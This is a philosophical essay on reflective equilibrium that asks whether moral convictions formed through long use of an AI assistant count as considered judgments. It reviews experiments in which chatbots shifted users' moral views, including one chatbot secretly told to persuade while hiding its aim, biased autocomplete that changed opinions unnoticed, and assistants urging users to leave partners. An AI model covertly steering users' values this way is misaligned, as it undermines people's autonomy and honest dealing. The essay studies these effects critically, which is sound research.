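# Whether AI-Shaped Moral Intuitions Still Count as Considered Judgments

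## Reflective equilibrium and the judgments it starts from

Reflective equilibrium is both a method for working out what to believe about morality and the state the method aims at. A person starts with moral judgments she already holds, looks for general principles that would account for them, and revises the judgments or the principles until the two agree. John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though he had set out much the same procedure in a 1951 paper, and Nelson Goodman had described a similar way of justifying rules of logic in 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and more philosophers use it than mention it. Anyone who defends a principle by testing it on examples is probably using some version of it.

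Rawls thought reflective equilibrium should start only from "considered judgments", which a person makes with confidence and under good conditions. It is a new question whether a conviction acquired through long use of an AI system can be a considered judgment, but the older work on the method supplies most of the terms for asking it.

### How the method works

Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in dividing the method into three stages. A person first collects her initial judgments about the subject. Many of these concern particular cases ("that dismissal was unjust"), but they may also include general convictions. She then tries to formulate principles that someone could apply to reach the same judgments without relying on a sense of justice. Her first attempt usually fails to match some of the judgments, so in the last stage she goes back and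 forth, dropping, adding or amending judgments and principles until they cohere. Rawls called this working "from both ends", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*. Most defenders of the method regard equilibrium as an ideal that a person may approach but never reach.

Cath uses an example from Philippa Foot and Judith Thomson. Five patients will die unless they get transplants, and a surgeon could save them by killing another patient, who refuses, and taking that patient's organs. Suppose a person judges that the surgeon may not do this, but is also drawn to a simple consequentialist principle, on which the right act is always the one with the best results. Five lives outweigh one, so the principle makes the killing obligatory, and she has to give something up. She could abandon the principle, conclude that her judgment about the surgeon was mistaken,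 or restrict the principle to acts that use nobody's body without consent. If she restricts it, she can then test the new version on further cases. For instance, if a doctor has enough of a drug to save either five patients or one, the restricted principle implies that the doctor should save the five, and she may well agree. Cath admits that advocates of the method have said less than one might like about how to choose between such repairs. The usual view is that the choice should depend on how strongly she holds the judgment and how much the principle explains.

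Sometimes a person gives up the judgment and keeps the principle. In *Reflective Equilibrium Without Intuitions?*, Brun (2013) imagines a supporter of gay marriage who relies on a principle about what consenting adults may do, then finds that he can no longer hold that polygamy is wrong. On Brun's account, he may drop this conviction but must explain why. He might say that it was always weak compared with a principle that covers many things he firmly believes, or that it was only a cultural prejudice. In the second explanation, he criticizes the judgment's origin rather than its content.

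This method makes it easy to overlook where a judgment came from. Cath stresses that principles have to fit the content of a judgment (that taking the organs is wrong), not the psychological fact that somebody believes it. Once a person admits the judgment, a principle that fits it gains the same support whether she got the judgment from her grandmother, a film or long thought. The judgment's history can count against it when she decides whether to admit it, or later, if she learns something about how people form such judgments that gives her reason to revise it.

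Only the wide version of the method uses that kind of knowledge. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person matches principles to her initial judgments and revises the few judgments that don't fit. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about persons, psychology, how society works and similar subjects. For the surgeon's case, this could include theories of rights and findings about why people recoil from the act. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide version, added that the background theories need some support independent of the judgments under examination, because otherwise they give the principles no additional support. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider all the relevant principles and arguments, but he and most of his successors endorse the wide version and discuss the narrow one mainly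 for contrast.

### Considered judgments and intuitions

In 1971, Rawls defined considered judgments as those "in which our moral capacities are most likely to be displayed without distortion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He meant, roughly, the judgments of someone who is confident, well informed and calm, and who has nothing to gain from the answer.

Rawls filters the data because the principles are meant to capture a person's sense of justice, and a judgment she makes in a panic, or in her own favour, is poor evidence of that sense. If she adjusts a principle to fit such a judgment, the principle inherits its fault. The damage can spread because principles and theories affect the outcome only through her judgments. Even the most elegant theory does not change the equilibrium if it fails to convince her. Soon after Rawls's book appeared, R. M. Hare and Peter Singer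 criticised this dependence, attacking the method as an attempt to rest moral principles on mere intuitions. Later critics added that it may only make a person's prejudices more consistent.

Agreement among the judgments does not answer the critics, since a set of prejudices can be perfectly coherent. Brun accepts the standard point that coherence cannot create justification out of nothing, and he therefore requires that at least some commitments have a little credibility of their own. How little is a matter that formal epistemologists have studied. Let *C* be the fact that a person is committed to a claim *p*. The results that Brun reports indicate that her commitment need not make *p* probable. It need only make *p* more probable than it was before:

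$$P(p \mid C) > P(p)$$

If the probability of *p* starts at 0.2 and her commitment raises it to 0.3, the commitment is evidence for *p*, even though *p* is still more likely false than true. If her commitment leaves the probability unchanged, it is no evidence. By the rules of probability, this happens exactly when she would have been equally likely to end up committed to *p* whether it was true or false. Requiring that a commitment be evidence is much weaker than applying Rawls's filter, and there is little reason to include a judgment that fails even this requirement in the starting data.

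Some philosophers do not filter judgments at the start. David Lewis held that our intuitions are simply opinions, some firmer than others, and that a philosopher should try to bring them all into equilibrium. On his view, a bad judgment can be rejected only later, during revision. But Rawls's view is the mainstream one, and it allows a judgment to be excluded at the start because of the conditions under which a person formed it.

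Lewis's word "intuitions" is common in this literature, but Brun thinks it causes trouble. On nearly all theories of intuition, a belief is not an intuition if the person holds it only because she consciously inferred it. Yet starting judgments can be inferred in this way. A utilitarian may accept a controversial claim solely because it follows from her theory, and that claim is then among her starting judgments when she takes up the process again.

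People can also have intuitions they are not committed to. Brun gives the example of a convinced Kantian who believes that lying is always wrong, but faces a situation where a lie seems permissible. If he decides that the intuition is misguided, it does not count against his theory. Similarly, Brun notes that someone who has come to think that allocating medical care by age might be acceptable may still have the sense that it is wrong. An intuition, then, is a judgment that strikes a person as right without her having inferred it. A considered judgment is one that she stands behind and that she made in conditions where her moral capacities were likely to work well. Many judgments are both intuitions and considered judgments.

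### Why AI raises the question

Considered judgments are also useful to designers of AI systems. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, first learn from vast amounts of text. Developers then commonly ask people to rank the model's answers, train a second model to predict those rankings, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Some developers also write down principles, often called a constitution, and have a model criticise and revise answers using them.

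Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that these procedures already resemble wide reflective equilibrium and would be easier to justify if they resembled it more. He compares raw training text to unfiltered initial judgments, and human preference rankings and early drafts of a constitution to considered judgments. Ethical theory, law and psychology supply the background theories. He argues that persistent conflicts between cases and principles should lead to changes in the constitution itself, which he thinks current practice tends to treat as fixed. He considers the analogy limited because the designers do the reflecting rather than the model.

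*Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could support a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium by comparing principles, generating counterexamples and finding inconsistencies among people's judgments. It also warns that fluency does not prove moral reliability, and that a single moderate answer can hide divisions between groups with incompatible values.

Each proposal is reasonable on its own, but together they form a loop. If people reflect with the help of AI systems, and designers then collect the results as human judgments, part of what they collect may have begun as AI output. In a hypothetical example, a company surveys 1,000 people about who should get scarce hospital beds. Of these, 600 have never discussed the matter with an AI system, and 300 of them favour a certain rule. The other 400 have discussed it at length with an assistant that leans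 towards the rule, and 320 of them favour it. The company finds 62 percent support. If the 400 had favoured the rule at the same rate as the rest, it would have found 50 percent. The extra 12 points come from the assistant's leaning, but the company can't distinguish them from other support using the survey alone.

Brophy lists biased human feedback as a weak point of his scheme and proposes vetting it with a wide range of background theories, including research on bias and cross-cultural studies. This should work well against biases that researchers have already studied. It works less well if the vetters rely on the same AI systems as the people who gave the feedback, because the check then lacks the independence that Daniels wanted from background theories.

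In one case, AI has already contributed to the principles. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values Anthropic intends for its assistant Claude, and the company says its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The January 2026 edition (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. It is hard to tell how much this matters, since Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and the human authors could reject anything a model proposed. Still, Brophy counts drafts of such documents among the considered judgments, and this one is not purely the work of humans.

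Similar worries are older than AI. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rawls recognised that people who grow up under social institutions get used to them and so become biased in favour of those institutions. This was one reason for his "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

### Ana's case

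The designers' problem rests on a simpler one about a single person. A year ago Ana, an imaginary hospital volunteer, was unsure whether scarce intensive-care beds should go to the patients who would gain the most years of life from treatment. Since then she has discussed many such cases with one AI assistant. The assistant chose the examples and framed them as totals of life-years, so that a choice between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old became a comparison of 40 years with 12. It also argued for the rule of choosing the larger total. Ana now finds the rule obvious. May she use this conviction as starting data?

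If she may count her conviction as a considered judgment, a principle of maximising life-years has some support before she has looked at any theory, and she must explain the conviction away to accept a rival principle, such as a lottery or priority for the sickest. Otherwise, maximising life-years is one candidate among several and needs support from her other judgments. Her hesitation a year ago would have been enough to exclude the thought, because Rawls sets aside judgments in which a person has little confidence.

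Whether the rule is correct is a separate matter. Ana could be right about the beds without being entitled to cite her conviction as evidence, and a judgment made under excellent conditions can still be wrong.

By Brun's condition, whether the rule is an intuition depends on whether Ana holds it because of an inference she was aware of, however obvious it now feels. If she holds it only because she once followed the assistant's argument to its conclusion, it is not an intuition. If the framing and the examples influenced her without any inference that she was aware of, it may be one. Brun leaves open how to classify people who have forgotten the inference behind a belief, and after a year of conversations Ana could easily be one of them. She does not need to know which case is hers, since starting data may be of either sort. Brun's distinction between a person's own understanding of why she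 believes something and the psychological mechanism that produced the belief matters more here. Ana may truthfully report that the rule just seems right to her, but her report does not establish what made it seem so.

The conviction's generality doesn't disqualify it either. Rawls allowed considered judgments at every level of generality, and for Brun a judgment differs from a principle in that somebody is committed to it, even where the content is the same. But a life-years principle will fit Ana's conviction perfectly because the two have the same content, so the fit supports neither. The natural check would be her verdicts on particular cases, but the assistant picked many of the cases she has judged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin's warning that mutual support among beliefs may come from "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations".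 The warning can apply to Ana even if she didn't disregard anything on purpose.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's real-world use of language models, includes a scheme for recognising distorted value judgments that exempts what it terms genuine moral learning. A user who reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values counts as having learned something, even if her position changed. Ana could sincerely claim all of this, but a year of one assistant's framing might have given her the same feeling even if she had learned nothing.

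## What it means for a moral judgment to be shaped by AI

Ana's feeling that she has learned something does not settle the matter, but we can ask what she would think if the year had gone differently. A moral judgment is AI-shaped if its content or strength would probably differ had the person used no AI system, or one with a different disposition.

The definition needs both comparisons because each misses some cases in which Ana's conviction is AI-shaped. Suppose that, without the assistant, she would have read a hospital leaflet that made the same case for life-years. She would then have favoured life-years anyway, but an assistant that leaned towards lotteries would have left her favouring lotteries. Or suppose every assistant on the market favours life-years. Switching to another would make no difference, but Ana might have stayed undecided if she had used none.

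Nobody can observe what Ana would have thought, so the definition depends only on what she probably would have thought. Experimenters work around this by giving different assistants to groups of similar people. They can then estimate how much the assistants mattered from the difference between the groups' averages, but they cannot tell from it which people's judgments depended on the assistants.

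An AI-shaped judgment may be an improvement. If Ana had wrongly believed that patients over 70 never survive intensive care, and the assistant had corrected her, her new verdict about them would be both AI-shaped and better informed. The definition covers only the user's own judgments. If Ana's sister adopted the life-years rule from Ana without ever using an AI system, her judgment would not count as AI-shaped, even though it has the same source.

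### Effects and channels

An assistant can affect a person's judgments in at least four ways. The most visible is reversing a verdict, as when someone who thought an act wrong comes to think it permissible. Ana never held the opposite view, but her confidence changed, and that can matter just as much in reflective equilibrium. Rawls's filter excludes judgments held with little confidence, so an assistant can add a judgment to Ana's starting data by making her surer of it, or remove one by making her doubt it.

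An assistant may also change which features of a case Ana thinks matter. She may now look first at remaining life-years and only later, if at all, ask who is sickest or who has waited longest. This can alter her verdicts on new cases even if she never revises an old one. Finally, an assistant may shape her first verdict on a question she had never considered, such as whether it is wrong to build a chatbot that imitates a dead relative. She has no earlier opinion to compare with, so a study that only measures people before and after they use an assistant will miss this effect. To detect it, a study has to compare people who used different assistants, or none.

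Ana's assistant influenced her through framings, examples and arguments. A framing is a way of describing a case, and describing patients as totals of life-years emphasizes their ages and hides most other things about them. The assistant also chose the example cases. Ana might have hesitated over two 30-year-olds, one of whom has a disability that will shorten her life, because under the rule the hospital would pass over the disabled patient. If the assistant never raised such a pair, she had no occasion to hesitate. An argument gives reasons for a conclusion, so Ana can restate it, look for a false premise and reject it. It is harder for her to reject a description or notice a missing example until something draws her attention to the alternative. Most experiments combine these kinds of influence, although a few vary the reasons an assistant gives.

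### Early results with trolley cases

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) describes an experiment using the trolley problem. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of the answers, followed by a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can save them by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger in front of the trolley.

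The advice influenced participants' verdicts in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Its effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human-sounding "moral advisor". Eighty percent of participants said they would have reached the same verdict without the advice. But the verdicts participants thought they would have reached still leaned towards whichever advice they had read. They had adopted a more or less random answer as their own opinion and could not correct for its influence afterwards.

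As planned in advance, Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who could later identify both the advice and its source. People who remember advice well may also be the people it affects most, so the size of the effect may not carry over to everyone. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, followed up with two studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as expert advice, but it did not affect some decisions, including those based on negative emotions.

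### Assistants that reason by rules or by consequences

Participants in the trolley study read a single answer and gave a verdict a few minutes later. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested real conversations and later checked whether the effects had lasted. They built two assistants on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and one from overall consequences (utilitarianism).

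In Study 1, 124 people took part in three sessions. They first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the assistants. Participants discussed every dilemma with it and gave their own verdict after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The conversations totaled 6,106 exchanges, or about two and a half per person per dilemma.

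Counting verdicts would not show what had changed in people's thinking, because someone who accepts killing one person to save five may care a great deal about the five or may have few qualms about killing. Lyu and colleagues separated these possibilities with a method called process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski had applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. It uses two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, a harmful act brings about the better outcome, so concern for outcomes favours the act and aversion to harm opposes it. In a congruent dilemma, a similar act does too little good to be worth it, so both considerations oppose it. In an invented example, a guard could break a prisoner's arm to find a hidden device. The dilemma is incongruent if the device is a bomb that will kill dozens of people, and congruent if it is a stink bomb.

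The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability *U*. If she does not, she rejects the act because it is harmful with probability *D*, and otherwise she accepts it. This gives two equations:

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) = U + (1-U)D$$

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent}) = (1-U)D$$

The utilitarian inclination, *U*, is the rate at which someone rejects the harmful act in congruent dilemmas minus the rate in incongruent ones. The deontological inclination, *D*, is the incongruent rate divided by 1 − *U*. Suppose two people each reject the harmful act in 2 of the 10 incongruent dilemmas. If one of them also rejects it in 9 of the 10 congruent dilemmas, her *U* is 0.7 and her *D* is about 0.67. If the other rejects it in only 7, his *U* is 0.5 and his *D* is 0.4. They accept sacrificing people for a greater good equally often, but he has much less aversion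 to harm. *D* can't be calculated for someone who always follows outcomes, because *U* is then 1 and the division is by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded one such participant from Study 1.

The averages below are on a scale where the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, is roughly 1.

| Assistant | Inclination | Before | Right after discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
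| Rule-based | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence-based | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequence-based | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each assistant raised the inclination that matched its own principles and did not significantly change the other. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and by 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe this as slight decay, which understates it, since the deontological difference had shrunk by about two fifths and the utilitarian one by about a quarter. They also suggest that utilitarian shifts last longer, because only the deontological inclination fell significantly between the last two sessions. But the deontological inclination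 fell by 0.23 and the utilitarian by 0.16, and the fact that only one fall was statistically significant is weak evidence that the two differ.

Every participant in Study 1 used an assistant, so repeating the dilemmas might have shifted everyone's judgments a little. But repetition cannot explain why the judgments of two randomly assigned groups diverged. The study directly compares the effects of differently disposed assistants, and the result is good evidence that many participants ended up with AI-shaped judgments.

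The average difference between the groups is much weaker evidence about any individual user. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations means a randomly chosen user of the consequence-based assistant would have a higher utilitarian score than a randomly chosen user of the rule-based one about 70 percent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. The same average shift could come from everyone moving moderately or from a minority moving a long way.

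Lyu and colleagues conclude from the two-week results that participants had internalised the assistants' arguments. A shift that lasts two weeks is more than politeness towards a chatbot. But the last session used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants could have repeated verdicts they remembered without having changed how they think. New dilemmas would have tested whether the assistants had changed participants' sense of which features matter.

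Study 2 came closer to such a test by asking about public policy. It had 274 American participants, including a control group that judged the dilemmas without an assistant. Participants who used the rule-based assistant scored 0.77 standard deviations above the control group in deontological inclination and 0.75 below it in utilitarian inclination, a drop that had not appeared in Study 1. Those who used the consequence-based assistant scored 0.67 above the control group in utilitarian inclination. All participants then rated 11 policies that their local government might adopt and that the assistants had not discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation, a ban on private firearms and the use of torture on terrorists.

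The rule-based assistant appeared to lower people's willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies, and their agreement with 10 of them, by raising their deontological inclination. The largest estimated effect, for abortion rights, was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Lyu and colleagues had predicted something like this, reasoning that a person anxious not to do wrong will avoid endorsing a change, whichever political side favours it. The consequence-based assistant had no detectable effect of this kind on any policy, perhaps because people who care about outcomes still disagree about what the outcomes will be.

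These policy figures are indirect effects, which combine the assistant's effect on an inclination with the statistical link between that inclination and opinions on the policy. The researchers assigned the assistants at random but could not assign the inclinations, so something else about the participants might explain part of the link. Several estimates also only narrowly exclude zero. The shift on the dilemmas is well supported, but its spread to other moral questions, though plausible, needs a more direct test.

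### Five-minute conversations

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, explicitly instructed their chatbot to persuade. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The cases were fairly ordinary, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler or a manager promoting a relative who works badly. After rating each case, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. Four conversations were about the case, and the other four were with a neutral chatbot about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight cases once more.

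The persuasive chatbot received the participant's first rating and secret instructions based on that rating. It was to make her more lenient if the rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. It was to work mainly through questions and comparisons and never reveal its aim. It could draw attention to foreseeable harm or the duties of a role to make her stricter, and to motives or the pressure of circumstances to make her more lenient. Most of these tactics are attempts to change which features of a case a person thinks about.

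Among the 26 people with data for the stricter direction, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 right after the conversation and was 4.67 two weeks later. In the lenient direction, which all 47 people experienced, it fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Ratings in the neutral condition showed no significant change. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved moved in the chatbot's direction much less consistently.

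Teng and colleagues say that the effects strengthened over the two weeks. The averages did move slightly further, but neither change between the second and third ratings was statistically significant. The claim rests on larger effect sizes at follow-up, which are also uncertain. The largest is given as 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the main text. Dividing the changes in the averages printed for the 26 by the pooled standard deviation gives about 0.95 at both times for the stricter direction, and 0.45 then 0.53 for the lenient one. Other formulas for repeated ratings give different values, but this simple calculation suggests persistence more than growth.

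The direction of the chatbot's persuasion raises a more serious problem. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for this by sorting the neutral cases by their first rating. Immediately after the conversations, neutral ratings had not moved while the others had, which is evidence that drift was not the whole explanation. By the follow-up, however, neutral ratings that began above 5 had also fallen significantly. Some of the leniency measured after two weeks may therefore not be due to the chatbot.

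The main summary measure does not remove this drift. It counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive for the persuasive conversations, but for the neutral ones it counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative. If high ratings drift down and low ones drift up, the drift cancels out in the neutral condition and accumulates in the persuasive one. The neutral conversations also didn't give people five extra minutes to think about the case, and perhaps any careful discussion makes people more moderate. The study could have tested this by trying to make some people with high ratings even stricter. Lyu and colleagues avoid the problem because they assigned assistants at random, not by people's starting opinions.

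Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. Their evidence is that participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But a person can notice that a chatbot is steering her and still like it, and it is hard to know what participants took "convincing" to mean after a conversation about cats. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have been better.

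The title's phrase "human moral values" is also too strong. The researchers picked cases on which people's opinions were likely to shift. In a pilot survey, average confidence in judgments about the eight cases ranged from 3.57 to 5.45 on a nine-point scale. Many people probably held these opinions too loosely for Rawls to count them as considered judgments. The experiment did not measure participants' confidence, so it can't show whether the conversations made them surer, which would be useful to know for reflective equilibrium.

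### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant can influence someone who has not asked it for advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

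*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in two experiments. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. On a five-point scale, this group ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote without help. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less. Since both groups saw the arguments, something about receiving them while writing must have added to their effect.

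Roughly 30 percent of the people with the biased assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. These people chose to reject the suggestions, so they may differ from the others in relevant ways. Still, rejecting an assistant's text does not seem to reliably prevent its bias from influencing a person's opinions.

The second experiment measured participants' opinions weeks beforehand and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The first two are plainly moral questions, while opinions on the other two also depend heavily on facts. Participants who used the assistant again moved towards its side, and the control group did not. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, and Scientific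 American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped."

Participants' reports give better evidence here than in the Hong Kong study that people were unaware of the AI's influence. According to Dolan, most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking.

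Warnings do work in some settings. In experiments with a medical task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people followed fewer wrong recommendations and took on less of the AI's bias when a message stressed how often the system made mistakes than when it stressed how often it was right. Perhaps this is because someone who expects errors in a medical recommendation can look for them, whereas it is much less clear what an error would look like in a suggested sentence about the death penalty. In any case, telling Ana that her assistant leans towards life-years would not be enough to show that she has corrected for it.

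The cause of this effect is uncertain. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or recall the assistant's points more easily. If a person infers her opinion from an essay that an assistant helped to write, her starting data for reflective equilibrium include a conclusion about herself that may be false. If the assistant only made certain points easier to recall, reminding her of others might undo the shift. The experiments did not test this, and they measured opinions only shortly after the writing.

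### Conversations outside experiments

*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence about ordinary use. Its four authors, two of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. One thing they looked for was "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user hands moral judgments over to the assistant. In a severe case, a user might say she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure the paper uses for illustration, that would mean 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily.

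In the moderate and severe cases, nearly all users asked for moral verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong", and they rarely pushed back. The assistant most often judged somebody's character. In one cluster of severe cases about romantic relationships, it called partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told users to leave them, without helping them work out what treatment they thought acceptable. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average.

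A Claude model classified the conversations. On a validation set, more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This measure counts a "severe" rating as a match when the human chose "moderate," so the rates are rough. They probably also leave out people like Ana. The scheme rates a conversation as mild if the user occasionally seeks the AI's opinion but keeps their own authority, even if the AI may subtly influence them. Ana discusses cases and makes up her own mind, so her conversations might never rate higher than mild. But a year of them has given her a new conviction.

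The study found no confirmed instance of a distorted value judgment but does not treat this as evidence that none occurred. Its method could detect one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and someone whose AI-shaped judgment feels like her own would have none to express. The transcripts also cannot show what users would have thought without Claude or with a different assistant, so they cannot establish that any particular judgment was AI-shaped.

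The experiments do make that comparison, but their assistants were unlike most that people use. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to persuade, the writing assistants argued for a chosen side, and Lyu and colleagues gave each of their assistants a single moral theory. ChatGPT in 2022 had no such instructions, and its answers supported both sides. Someone who consulted it often might have been pushed in both directions, with little net effect. The effect of a steady lean like that of Ana's assistant could accumulate over a year, or friends, newspapers and her work at the hospital could counteract it. No experiment described here exposed people to an assistant for more than a few hours, so none shows which would happen.

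A measured shift in moral judgment is also not necessarily a distortion. In Lyu and colleagues' study, users of the two assistants came to disagree about the same dilemmas, so if those dilemmas have correct answers, some of the users were wrong. But some may have shifted because they encountered a good reason for the first time, and inclination scores don't distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

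## Rawls's conditions applied to an AI-shaped judgment

An AI can shape a judgment without distorting it, so the history of Ana's conviction does not by itself exclude it from her starting data. Rawls proposed conditions for which judgments belong in that data, briefly in *A Theory of Justice* and at more length in a 1951 paper, and Ana can meet nearly all of them.

### The short list of 1971

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Rawls's 1971 conditions as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to make the right decision. A person has the ability if she is reasonably well informed, and the opportunity if she is not, for example, frightened or upset. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, also mentions tiredness and intoxication. She has the desire if she wants the correct answer and does not stand to gain or lose by it, although Rawls thought it enough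 that she had no desire to get it wrong. She must also be confident in her judgment.

Ana meets all of Rawls's conditions. She knows a fair amount about intensive care from her work at the hospital, and she talks to the assistant at home, in no hurry or distress. She is now sure of the life-years rule, and neither she nor anyone close to her needs a bed. The company that runs the assistant might profit if hospitals adopted the rule, but his condition on self-interest covers only what the judge herself stands to gain. The conversations may even have helped her meet the conditions, because the assistant taught her medical facts she had not known.

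Knight makes the first condition stricter by excluding any judgment that rests on a logical or factual error. If the assistant had understated how long older patients live after treatment, and Ana had relied on its figures, her conviction would not count until she had corrected the figures and still held it. But an assistant can influence someone without telling her anything false. Ana's assistant could have given her accurate life expectancies in every case and never mentioned who had waited longest.

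The 1971 conditions all describe Ana as she is when she makes the judgment. Harvard University's *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), a handout for a philosophy course, notes that none of Rawls's filters excludes a judgment because of its source. It also distinguishes "current time-slice" theories, on which a belief's justification depends only on what is true of the person when she holds it, from historical theories, on which it can also depend on how she came to hold it. Applied as they stand, the 1971 conditions work like a time-slice theory. Suppose a nurse reached the life-years rule after 30 years on the ward. If she and Ana are equally informed, calm, disinterested and sure, both convictions qualify.

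### The longer list of 1951

*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951) sets conditions on the judge as well as on the judgment. A competent moral judge has at least normal intelligence, knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and knows the facts of the case. She is also reasonable and sympathetically understands the interests at stake. Rawls refused to define competence by the principles a judge accepts. He wanted to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to apply it, and the argument would be circular if applying it were what made them competent. So Ana's belief in maximising life-years does not by itself disqualify her as a competent judge.

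Ana might fail Rawls's conditions for other reasons. Rawls says a reasonable person knows, or tries to know, her own leanings and makes a conscientious effort to take them into account. Ana could make that effort once she learned that her assistant leans towards life-years. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment could not correct for ChatGPT's influence, but Rawls requires only that a person try to do so.

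His demand for sympathetic understanding is harder to satisfy. The judge must imagine all the conflicting interests and give each the care she would give it if it were her own. Comparing 40 years with 12 leaves out most of what a 70-year-old patient has at stake, such as a wife who depends on him or his wish not to lose the bed because of his age. If Ana no longer thinks of such things, she is not judging competently. If she imagines them fully and still prefers the younger patient, the assistant's framing is less likely to explain her verdict. This is probably the most useful of Rawls's requirements against a one-sided framing, but Ana can give proper care only to the interests that occur to her.

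The 1951 paper then sets seven conditions on the judgment itself. It considers only judgments about particular cases, so Ana's general rule would not qualify, although Rawls had lifted this restriction by 1974. To apply the 1951 conditions, suppose Ana's hospital has one free bed and two patients who need it, one aged 30 and the other 70. Ana has no part in the decision, but she judges that the younger patient should get the bed.

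The first two conditions are that the judge will not suffer for her judgment and will not gain from it in any immediate and personal way. Ana meets both. The third is that the case involves a real conflict of interests, preferably one that is fairly easy and likely to come up in ordinary life, so that people have had a chance to reflect on it. Ana's case is real, though harder than Rawls preferred. Because this condition excludes all hypothetical cases, it rules out every verdict she gave on an invented patient in her conversations, as well as the invented dilemmas that Lyu and colleagues used. But it admits her verdict on the two real patients, even if she gave it because of a year spent discussing hypothetical ones.

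Fourth, a careful inquiry into the facts must come before the judgment, and everyone concerned must have had a fair opportunity to state their side. Rawls meant the people whose interests conflict in the case at hand, so Ana's judgment can meet this condition even though her assistant argued for only one side. She only has to ask the nurses about both patients and listen to both families, and she can do that without ever hearing anyone defend a lottery.

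The fifth condition is that the judgment feels certain. The sixth is that it is stable, which for Rawls meant there is evidence that competent judges at other times and places have mostly judged similar cases the same way. If a third of them decided one way, a third decided the other way and the rest said they did not know, none of their verdicts would count as considered judgments. Rawls thought it unreasonable to be confident that a judgment is correct when competent people disagree about it.

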